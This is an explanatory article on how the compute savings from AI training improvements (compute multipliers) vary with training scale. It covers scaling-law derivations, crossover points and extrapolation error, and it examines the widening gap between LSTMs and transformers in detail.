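# How the compute savings from AI training improvements change with training scale

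## Compute multipliers and why they can change with scale

A compute multiplier measures how much computation an improvement to AI training saves. It is the computation the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the computation the new method needs. Developers often quote it as a single number, but for some improvements it depends on the size of the training run. One example is the move from the LSTM, the usual neural network for language until about 2017, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network on the same text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

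A multiplier is usually assumed to be the same at every scale. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, explains how AI companies use the term. With a 2x multiplier, a company can get for $5 million the performance that used to cost $10 million, and for $50 million what used to cost $100 million. He writes that companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. His example assumes the same multiplier at both budgets. But a developer who had measured the transformer's advantage only at the lower level of accuracy would have underestimated it at the higher one by a factor of 3.7.

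### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model it depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D, the number of tokens of training text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate:

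C ≈ 6ND

Running one token through the network takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The estimate leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones in a transformer. This part grows with the length of text the model handles at once, and Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because it was small in their models. Leaving it out can matter when comparing two methods that differ in this part of their compute. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) introduces an architecture that uses fewer attention operations, and its multiplier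 grows with the length of the text.

A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the correct token.

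Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to this fall:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the fitted curve approaches but never goes below. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Many sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model could not always predict the next word with certainty. E should depend on the dataset and not on the model. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 and list earlier estimates, mostly for web text, ranging from 1.68 to 2.01.

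The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its height, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows. For a transformer of current design, Gundlach and colleagues fit an exponent of 0.093, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.81. They give the corresponding exponent for Hoffmann and colleagues as 0.154, which would multiply it by 0.70. The two groups used different training text and split it into tokens differently, so comparing methods requires experiments that hold both fixed. On a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the scaling law is a straight line with slope −a.

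A given compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for the compute used. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find that split. They concluded that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, should have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, and it clearly outperformed Gopher. The scaling law above describes compute-optimal runs, one for each budget. If a comparison uses a poor split for the older method and a good split for the newer one, the multiplier will include a saving that the older method could also have had with a better split.

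### From an experiment to a multiplier

Researchers measure what one component contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove the component or swap it for an older version and leave everything else unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues ablated several parts of a small transformer and its training recipe, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on text outside the training set.

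Suppose an older method, the baseline, needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0, and a new method needs 5 × 10¹⁹. The multiplier at that loss is 2. If the baseline needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the multiplier at that loss is 4. Both figures are correct, but neither alone fully describes the new method, because its multiplier changes with scale.

The same ratio is also called compute-equivalent gain, a term from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). That paper covers enhancements that developers add after the main training run, and it uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It estimates the gain by finding a smaller model with the enhancement that outscores a larger model without it, then dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. The result is a lower bound because the smaller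 model scored higher.

Gundlach and colleagues generalize the compute multiplier from a single number to a function of compute, the gain function f. The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The multiplier a developer quotes is the value of f at one point. The function may be undefined at some points, because if the old method stops improving before it reaches a given level of performance, no amount of compute will get it there.

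### Four patterns

On the logarithmic plot, the horizontal distance between two methods' lines represents the multiplier. That distance changes from left to right unless the lines are parallel.

When two methods have parallel scaling lines, the compute multiplier between them is constant. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) found that making transformers deeper relative to their width gave a multiplier that stayed near 1.08 from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. A constant gain can look like a shrinking one if you compare only the losses. As *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* points out, both methods approach the same irreducible loss, so the difference between their losses goes to zero even though the compute multiplier does not change.

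If the new method's line is both lower and steeper, the gain grows with compute. Chen and colleagues report this for model growth. They train a shallower transformer for at least half of the run, copy its middle layers to make it deeper, and then continue training. Together with a small change to the connections between groups of layers, growth gave a multiplier of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰. They repeated the comparison on a second dataset and then trained one model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the fitted curve predicted, which is fair evidence that the trend continues beyond the fitted range.

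If the lines converge, the new method starts ahead, but its gain shrinks with scale because its line is less steep. Chen and colleagues cite the Gopher developers' observation that techniques that help at small scale can lose their advantage at larger scale. Researchers sometimes disagree about which pattern an improvement follows, as with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which the advantage of these models diminished with size, though they suspected that the work understated the benefit because it used a fixed amount of training text. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage grows with compute.

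Lines that converge may eventually cross. At the crossover point, the two methods perform equally and the multiplier is 1. Beyond it, the ranking reverses. A reversal can also favour the new method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than the baseline in small runs and better in large ones. A developer who tests ideas only in small experiments would discard such an algorithm.

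Real curves can also bend, in which case one improvement may follow different patterns over different ranges of compute.

### Whether a better method can change the exponent

For several years, researchers commonly expected nearly all gains to be constant across scales. The main empirical source for this view was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a large Baidu study of translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team trained models on successively larger portions of each dataset, looked for the best model size for each portion, and fitted power laws to the error. Within a task, different methods had almost the same exponent. In word prediction, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks both had exponents within 1 percent of 0.0656, despite their rather different internal structures. Two speech recognition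 systems shared an exponent of about 0.299. For models that predict text character by character, changing the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters during training) from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the error by about 5 percent but moved the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954.

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models shift the error curve but don't change its exponent. They inferred that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones, provided the small datasets were big enough for the power law to hold.

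The study's curves, however, plot error against the amount of data, not compute. In the character experiment, the best model size grew as the amount of data raised to the power of 0.78 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.92 with Adam. Two methods can therefore improve equally fast with data while one's compute use grows faster than the other's. The study also included no transformers.

Researchers now dispute the claim. Gundlach and colleagues fit different exponents to LSTMs and transformers, although they find little difference between early and current transformers. Chen and colleagues find that both model growth and their change to the connections between layers raise the exponent. They suggest that others might have missed such effects because a modified transformer lost its advantage in the exponent when they trained it with settings tuned for the standard one.

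Liu and Gore (2026) defend the older view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that general features of current language models fix the exponents, so the details of architecture and data change only the coefficients. They divide the reducible loss into three parts. One is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, one to the model's width and one to its depth. When compute is split optimally among training time, width and depth, the overall exponent is one sixth. Liu and Gore show that the losses of three families of transformers agree with these values, but they present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

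Such agreement is a weak test of whether multipliers change with scale. If a multiplier rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute, the two exponents differ by only about 4 percent. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary freely, they get values from 0.31 to 0.37 within a single model family, which is enough variation to hide a 4 percent difference. Controlled comparisons like those of Chen and colleagues are better suited to detecting such a small difference, but they cover a limited range of scales. All but one of their runs used about 10²⁰ FLOP or less, and the networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters.

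Researchers still need to determine which kinds of improvement yield gains that vary with scale. They also need to determine why, since a widening gap between two methods can reflect a real difference or a badly tuned baseline. A further question is how scale dependence affects the use of a single number to describe progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a rate stated without reference to the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the influence of gains that grow with compute as weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future, and as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if they leave compute unlimited.

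## How two scaling curves produce a changing multiplier

The scaling laws of two methods are enough to derive a formula for the multiplier between them. Suppose a developer trains an older and a newer method on the same text, and both approach the same irreducible loss E:

Old method: L = E + A₁·C^(−a)

New method: L = E + A₂·C^(−b)

Let C₁ be the compute the old method needs to reach some loss, and C₂ the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. The reducible parts are then equal:

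A₁·C₁^(−a) = A₂·C₂^(−b)

The multiplier M is C₁/C₂. Solving this equation for C₂ gives M in terms of the old method's compute:

M = (A₁/A₂)^(1/b) · C₁^(1 − a/b)

Solving it for C₁ gives M in terms of the new method's compute:

M = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a) · C₂^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, compute is raised to the power of zero in both formulas, so the multiplier is constant at (A₁/A₂)^(1/a). Language models have small exponents, so a modest difference in the coefficients gives a large saving. With an exponent of 0.09, a coefficient 10 percent lower gives a multiplier of 3.2. The multiplier rises with compute if b is larger than a and falls if b is smaller.

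Setting C₁ equal to C₂ gives the crossover point:

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(b − a))

The two formulas for the multiplier then become (C₁/C*)^(1 − a/b) and (C₂/C*)^(b/a − 1). When the new method has the larger exponent, it is worse than the old one below C* and better above it.

In a Tencent study, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a constant multiplier and a changing one in the same set of models. Most language models that accept images contain a vision encoder, a separately pretrained network that turns an image into a form the language model can use. The study compared such models with ones that take in patches of raw pixels directly. On plain text, the exponents were 0.0973 without the encoder and 0.0979 with it, and the multiplier for removing the encoder stayed near 0.98. On text that accompanies images, they were 0.378 without it and 0.300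 with it, so removing the encoder takes more compute in small runs and should take less in large ones. The fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about six times the largest budget in the fit. They cross early for science and mathematics and much later for image captions, which rely more on visual detail.

### Whose compute the multiplier refers to

Gundlach and colleagues' fits to their own small training runs show how much the choice between the two formulas can matter. The fitted coefficient and exponent are 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM, and 86.2 and 0.093 for a modern transformer. These values put the crossover near 9 × 10¹² FLOP. The fitted range starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times higher, so the crossover is not evidence that LSTMs are better in very small runs. Within the fitted range, the transformer is always ahead.

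The formulas give these multipliers:

| Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier if the LSTM uses this compute | Multiplier if the transformer uses this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

The last row uses the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with that much compute using about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 365 times less. An LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3,600 times more, to match a transformer trained with that much compute. Both multipliers are correct, but the first compares the methods at the loss the LSTM reaches and the second at the lower loss the transformer reaches.

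At any given compute, raising the multiplier indexed by the old method's compute to the power b/a gives the multiplier indexed by the new method's compute. For LSTMs and transformers, b/a is about 1.39, so a multiplier of 365 on the first index becomes 3,600 on the second. The choice of index hardly matters when the exponents are close. For model growth, where the exponents differ by 4 percent, a multiplier of 1.8 on one index would be 1.84 on the other.

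Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the old method's compute, but their headline figures appear to use the new method's. They attribute a gain of 1,309 at the 2023 compute level to the move from LSTMs to transformers of 2017 design with a good split between model size and data. Their fit for that older transformer, which has a coefficient of 74.9 and an exponent of 0.089, gives a multiplier of about 1,400 when the transformer uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but only about 234 when the LSTM uses that much.

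All these recalculations use rounded coefficients and exponents. At the two losses where the paper reports multipliers of 7.9 and 29 for the current transformer, the rounded values give 6.8 and 25. The recalculations are accurate enough to distinguish 365 from 3,600, but not accurate to three significant digits.

The choice of index also affects multipliers below 1. Chen, Ni and colleagues report a multiplier of 0.62 for removing the vision encoder at 10²¹ FLOP, their largest fitted budget. Their exponents and crossover give that value if 10²¹ FLOP is the compute used by the model without the encoder, but 0.69 if it is the compute used by the model with the encoder.

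### Different floors, bent curves and benchmark scores

The formulas assume that both methods have the same irreducible loss. If the old method's irreducible loss is higher, the multiplier changes even when the exponents and coefficients are the same. Suppose both methods have an exponent of 0.09 and equal coefficients, but the irreducible loss is 1.95 for the old method and 1.90 for the new one. The multiplier is then 1.8 at a loss of 2.90, 3.2 at a loss of 2.40 and about 2,200 at a loss of 2.00. It is undefined at or below 1.95, because the old method cannot reach those losses.

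Over a limited range of compute, a lower floor is hard to distinguish from a larger exponent. In this example, an exponent about 8 percent larger would also raise the multiplier from 1.8 to 3.2 over the same range.

Some researchers treat the floor as depending on the architecture as well as the text. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, describe it as the lowest loss that a given architecture can achieve on a given dataset. Training runs of ordinary size can seldom show whether two architectures have different floors. Chen, Ni and colleagues had six points for each kind of model, spread over a tenfold range of compute. With so few points, a higher floor and a steeper slope can fit about as well as a lower floor and a shallower slope. They therefore imposed one floor on both kinds of model, which they call an assumption. Their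 main result, that the model without the encoder has the larger exponent, held when they varied the floor from 5 to 145 percent of the fitted value.

A multiplier can also change because one of the curves is not a power law. In a comparison of optimizers, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted a sum of two power laws above a shared floor:

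L = E + A·C^(−p) + B·C^(−q)

The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster as compute grows, so the curve is steep at low compute and flatter at high compute. When two methods follow such curves, the multiplier between them can rise over one range of compute and fall over another, and no single pair of exponents describes it. A poor rule for splitting compute between model size and data can also bend a curve, even if the method itself scales normally.

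A model component of fixed size can also change a fitted exponent. The exponents of 0.378 and 0.300 in the Tencent study are based only on the language model's compute. When the team added the vision encoder's compute, the exponent for the models that use the encoder rose from 0.300 to 0.362, although no model's loss had changed. The encoder stays the same size while the language model grows, so including it raises the compute of small runs by a larger percentage, which steepens the fitted line. This removes most of the gap between the exponents, but the team expects the gap to return in larger runs, where the encoder's share of the compute becomes negligible.

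The multiplier also depends on how performance is measured, because models trained by different methods can have the same loss but different benchmark scores. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues estimate that model growth gives a multiplier of 1.8 on loss at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. When they used scores on CORE, a combined benchmark, and set the targets to those of successively larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the multiplier rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Their grown models scored slightly better than standard ones with the same loss, which would explain at least part of the difference. Performance improves slowly with compute, so even a slight advantage in score can take a lot of extra compute to match.

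### How errors grow under extrapolation

Small exponents make multipliers sensitive to small errors in the loss. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 16 percent in the compute needed to reach it.

An error in the exponent does more damage the further a curve is extended. Suppose experiments have fixed the old method's loss at some compute C₀, but the estimate of its exponent a is wrong by a small amount δ. The estimate of C₁, and with it the multiplier, is then wrong by a factor of about

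(C₁/C₀)^(δ/a)

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in loss forecasts, where the uncertainty from the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured runs.

The anchor of a curve is the point C₀ that stays fixed when its exponent changes. Gundlach and colleagues give the LSTM exponent a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.001. If the LSTM curve is anchored at 10¹⁷ FLOP, inside the measured range, moving the exponent by 0.001 changes the multiplier for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP from 3,600 to about 2,700 in one direction or 4,900 in the other.

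Changing the exponent but leaving the coefficient at 39.7 gives a much wider range, from about 1,500 to 8,800. Keeping the coefficient fixed makes the curve pivot at 1 FLOP, where C^(−a) equals 1 for every value of a. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the reducible loss has therefore already moved by 4 percent, away from the losses measured in the experiments. The wider range mixes real uncertainty about the slope with curves that contradict the data. Gundlach and colleagues make this point in their sensitivity analysis, which tries larger changes to the exponents and also finds a much narrower range when the curves are anchored within the measured compute range.

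The multiplier indexed by LSTM compute is less sensitive to the exponent. With the same anchor and the same change in the exponent, it goes from about 320 to 410. Calculating it requires extending the LSTM curve only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The multiplier indexed by transformer compute requires extending that curve to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several hundred million times the anchor's compute.

Crossover points can be even more fragile, because their formula contains the power 1/(b − a). For the LSTM and the transformer this power is about 38, so a 1 percent change in the ratio of the coefficients moves the crossover by almost half. The exponents in the Tencent study are further apart, so the same change would move that crossover by about 14 percent. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested their estimate of 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Resampling the errors of the fit gave an 80 percent interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to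 1.0 × 10²². Leaving out one budget at a time gave values from 4.3 × 10²¹ to 9.8 × 10²¹, and moving the floor by up to 10 percent gave 4.8 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²¹. These checks give the same order of magnitude, but they all depend on the curves keeping their shape beyond the data.

Far beyond the data, the comparison depends mostly on the estimated loss floors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to independent samples, each with 128 training runs of models between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agree near the data but diverge farther out, and their estimates of the floor vary widely. The method with the lowest extrapolated loss may therefore be the one whose floor the fit happened to underestimate. Extrapolation over one order of magnitude worked well in the same experiments.

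### What sets the exponent

If the training data alone determined the exponent, better methods could change only the coefficient, and each improvement would multiply compute efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Researchers expected roughly this because of several theories.

One theory treats each example as a point on a surface with d dimensions, called the data manifold. More parameters or more data let a network divide this surface into smaller regions and make a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them, so progress is slow when d is large. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives an exponent of about 4/d for the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of data. In its experiments, changing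 the dataset or adding noise to the inputs strongly affected the exponent, while merging image categories into broader ones had no effect. The predicted link between the exponent and d held well for artificial data but was less clear for standard image datasets.

Another theory treats learning as the acquisition of separate skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and that the k-th skill is needed at a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After the network has learned n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the reducible loss also falls as a power of model size, with the same exponent α. In this model, an architecture that stored each skill in half as many parameters would need half the parameters to reach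 the same loss at every scale, which is a constant gain. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence for the theory in real language models, where the frequencies of the skills they identified roughly follow a power law that matches the measured exponent.

A more recent theory predicts the exponent from statistics of the text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that more training text lets a model detect relations between words that are further apart. They measure one exponent, γ, for how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, and another, β, for how quickly correlations between words fade with distance. They predict that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent γ/(2β). This prediction matched results from two transformer designs on two text datasets.

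Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation assumes that the network quickly learns whatever lies within the distance it can use. They expect shallow networks and some older methods to fail this condition and to scale worse. The data would then set the exponent only for architectures that meet the condition. That could explain why Gundlach and colleagues find a large difference in exponent between LSTMs and transformers but little between old and new transformers. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory on transformers.

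Other results weaken the link between the exponent and power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that scaling laws appear even when correlations in the training data do not follow a power law. Liu and Gore attribute the exponents to general features of language models. They suggest that theories based on data statistics describe only an early stage of training, before the loss begins to fall faster.

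Bordelon and colleagues show that the way a network learns can change the exponent while the data stay the same. They compare two versions of a simplified network that can be analysed mathematically. One version keeps the internal features it starts with and learns only how to combine them. The other also adjusts the features during training, which is called feature learning. A number β, unrelated to the one in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, describes how easy the task is for the initial features. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time with an exponent of β as long as model size is not the limit. With feature learning, the exponent becomes

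β · max(1, 2/(1 + β))

Feature learning doesn't change the exponent for easy tasks, where β is above 1. For hard tasks, it raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67 when β is 0.5, and from 0.1 to 0.18 when β is 0.1. The harder the task, the closer the exponent comes to doubling. Bordelon and colleagues consider hard tasks more typical of real datasets, and found the predicted improvement in experiments with small nonlinear networks, including image models.

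This result disproves the general claim that the data alone determine the exponent. It does not explain the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because both already adjust their features during training. The optimizer may also affect the exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained simplified models with fixed random features on data whose statistics were chosen to resemble those of language. The exponent for model size was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and about 0.31 with the natural gradient, which rescales each update using the curvature of the loss. They leave open whether any of this difference holds for large language models, and note recent evidence that the advantage of such methods may shrink with scale.

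## The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its memory, after each token. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. The network can use earlier text only through this memory. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every earlier token in its context, the stretch of text it handles at once. Attention compares the current position with each of these sets and draws most on the relevant ones, so the transformer can use a name from 500 tokens ago as directly as one from five tokens ago.

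Larger models may benefit more from this direct access. Common short phrases occur so often that even a small model learns them. Much of the remaining improvement has to come from rarer patterns, many of which connect distant words. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also implies that an architecture that tends to lose distant words falls further behind as training grows.

### Early comparisons

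Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with a context of 1,024 tokens. With equal parameter counts, the LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but did worse on later ones. Among the transformers, loss fell as a power of a token's position in the context, and it fell faster in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models recognize patterns more quickly. The results fit the idea that models use context better with scale. They do not provide a compute multiplier, because the LSTMs and transformers were compared by model size rather than by compute.

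In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs and transformers by compute, using speech instead of text. They worked at Amazon and used 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands, divided into 100 frames per second. Each model had to reconstruct the current frame and predict the next nine. The models differed only in the middle part, which was either an LSTM or a transformer.

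The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving it took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. Both fits approached the same irreducible loss. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformers to overtake them if the trends continued. Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models, so separate tuning might have changed either exponent.

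### The experiments on text

Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly in language models. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Both used the same tokenizer, optimizer (AdamW, a variant of Adam) and sequence length (128 tokens). Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the compute-optimal amount, so that no run would stop too early to reach its best loss for the compute used.

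They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. At four or more model sizes, they tried rates between 0.001 and 0.1, then searched in finer steps. They fitted a power law relating the best rate to network width and used it to set the rate at every size. Each family received the same amount of tuning.

The LSTM's settings were based on those that Melis and colleagues published in 2017, when LSTMs were still the leading design. One important change was removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout prevents a model from memorizing a small dataset, but C4 is large enough that memorization was not a problem. Removing dropout lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. Keeping it would have widened the gap to the transformer for a reason unrelated to architecture.

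To find each family's scaling law, they took the lowest loss any of its models reached at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, which gave the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093. When they let the irreducible loss vary between 1.3 and 2.2, the fitted values for both families were close to 1.9, which gives some support for using the same value for both.

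The transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a multiplier of about 77. These figures come from the paper's latest version, dated November 2026. Commentators often quote different figures from the first version, dated November 2025. For example, a newsletter post from the research organization Epoch AI gives 6.3 and 26 at those two losses, and Forethought gives about 91 for 2017.

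Other estimates of the compute savings from replacing LSTMs with transformers are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about a 60-fold gain to the transformer, based on published results instead of new training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20-fold to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' own fits for a transformer of 2017 design give about 40-fold, within that range, if the LSTM uses 10¹⁹ FLOP, but about 130-fold if the transformer does.

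### How far the curves reach beyond the data

Even the gap of 29 appears to depend partly on extrapolation. An LSTM with 20.5 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. At that compute, the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8, and it reaches 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Over the range that the LSTM runs seem to cover, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the fitted multiplier rises from about 7 to 14. That is a clear increase, but over only one order of magnitude of compute.

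The estimates for 2023 extend the curves by about five more orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's post calls the experiments suggestive but objects to extrapolating this far from a single study that used little compute. It adds that the gap might widen over one range of compute but not another. Experiments with larger models would test this directly.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain by 2023, which also includes other improvements, depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they changed that difference by 25 percent in each direction, with the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

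Uncertainty about the LSTM's slope alone can produce a range this wide. With the same anchor, raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0735 lowers the multiplier for a current transformer at the 2023 level from about 3,600 to 500. Lowering the exponent to 0.0605 raises the multiplier to about 39,000. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the gap widens than of how large it becomes.

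A 25 percent change is far larger than the statistical error in the LSTM's exponent, which is only about 4 percent of the difference between the exponents. But that error only reflects how closely the measured points fit a line. A better LSTM, or the same one with better settings, might follow a different line.

However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded from historical data that changes in scaling exponents, while theoretically plausible, had probably not been large. The paper tested statistical models in which the exponents could change over time. A model in which all progress came from such changes predicted held-out results about as poorly as models with no algorithmic progress at all. When the fit also allowed progress that left the exponents unchanged, changes in the exponents contributed little.

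This is only moderate evidence against a widening gap. In the statistical models, exponents change at a steady rate over the years, whereas the move from LSTMs to transformers was a single switch. Compute also rose over those years, so one method whose gain grows with compute can look much like a steady series of new methods whose gains don't depend on compute. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training both architectures at the same scales.

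### Whether the LSTM was a fair baseline

The experiments compare a transformer that had years of refinement with an LSTM that few researchers had tried to scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and that a thorough search of the settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. As a precedent, they cite stochastic gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training transformers. Later work found that the right settings remove most of the difference.

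The number of layers is one possible source of bias. The LSTMs in the main experiments all had a single layer and grew only in width. The transformers also grew deeper, because Gundlach and colleagues used one layer for every 16 units of width, which implies 2 to 16 layers for their widths of 32 to 256 units.

Most of the parameters in these single-layer LSTMs are in the vocabulary table, which stores a list of numbers for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. In an LSTM with 20.5 million parameters, the table holds about 94 percent of them and the recurrent layer about 6 percent. In the largest transformer, the table holds about 44 percent. The LSTM also uses the table to produce its predictions, so the table accounts for most of the training compute. Experiments at these sizes therefore provide little evidence about how a large recurrent network would use additional compute.

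Gundlach and colleagues found that a two-layer LSTM did noticeably worse than a single-layer one at both the smallest and the largest size. Their choice of a single layer also agrees with Melis and colleagues' results for LSTMs with about 10 million parameters, and with Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs work best with one layer for every 256 units of width.

This is a good defence of the measured runs but less convincing for the extrapolation. Under the same rule, an LSTM 1,024 units wide should have four layers and one 4,096 units wide should have sixteen, yet the estimate for 2023 assumes that much larger LSTMs would continue along a line fitted to one-layer networks. Droppo and Elibol also gave their deeper LSTMs layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. A check on two-layer LSTMs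 without these features does not show how deeper LSTMs with them would scale.

The short sequences could bias the result in either direction. In a sequence of 128 tokens, a transformer has little distant text to exploit. If direct access to distant words is its main advantage, longer sequences should widen the gap. But the LSTMs were limited even more tightly, because Gundlach and colleagues followed the usual practice of calculating parameter adjustments over a short stretch of text, here 32 tokens. An LSTM can carry information further than that, but this method gives it no direct signal about what to remember for longer. If larger models gain more from distant words, the limit would hurt large LSTMs more than small ones and flatten their curve. Training with a longer limit would show how much of the difference in slope it causes.

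Gundlach and colleagues note that their transformer results agree with earlier work. Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and slightly different text, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. This makes it unlikely that an error in the transformer runs caused the gap. The comparison is not evidence about the LSTM's exponent, which has much less earlier work behind it. The difference was in the same direction but smaller in the speech experiments, where the ratio of the transformer's exponent to the LSTM's was 1.18, compared with 1.39 in text.

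### Modern recurrent networks

If a fixed-size memory were enough to cause the lower exponent, newer recurrent networks should have a lower exponent too. xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, uses a matrix as its memory, which gives it more room to store earlier text. Unlike the original LSTM, it can process all the tokens of a training sequence in parallel. It also stacks many layers, alternating recurrent and feedforward layers as a transformer alternates attention and feedforward layers.

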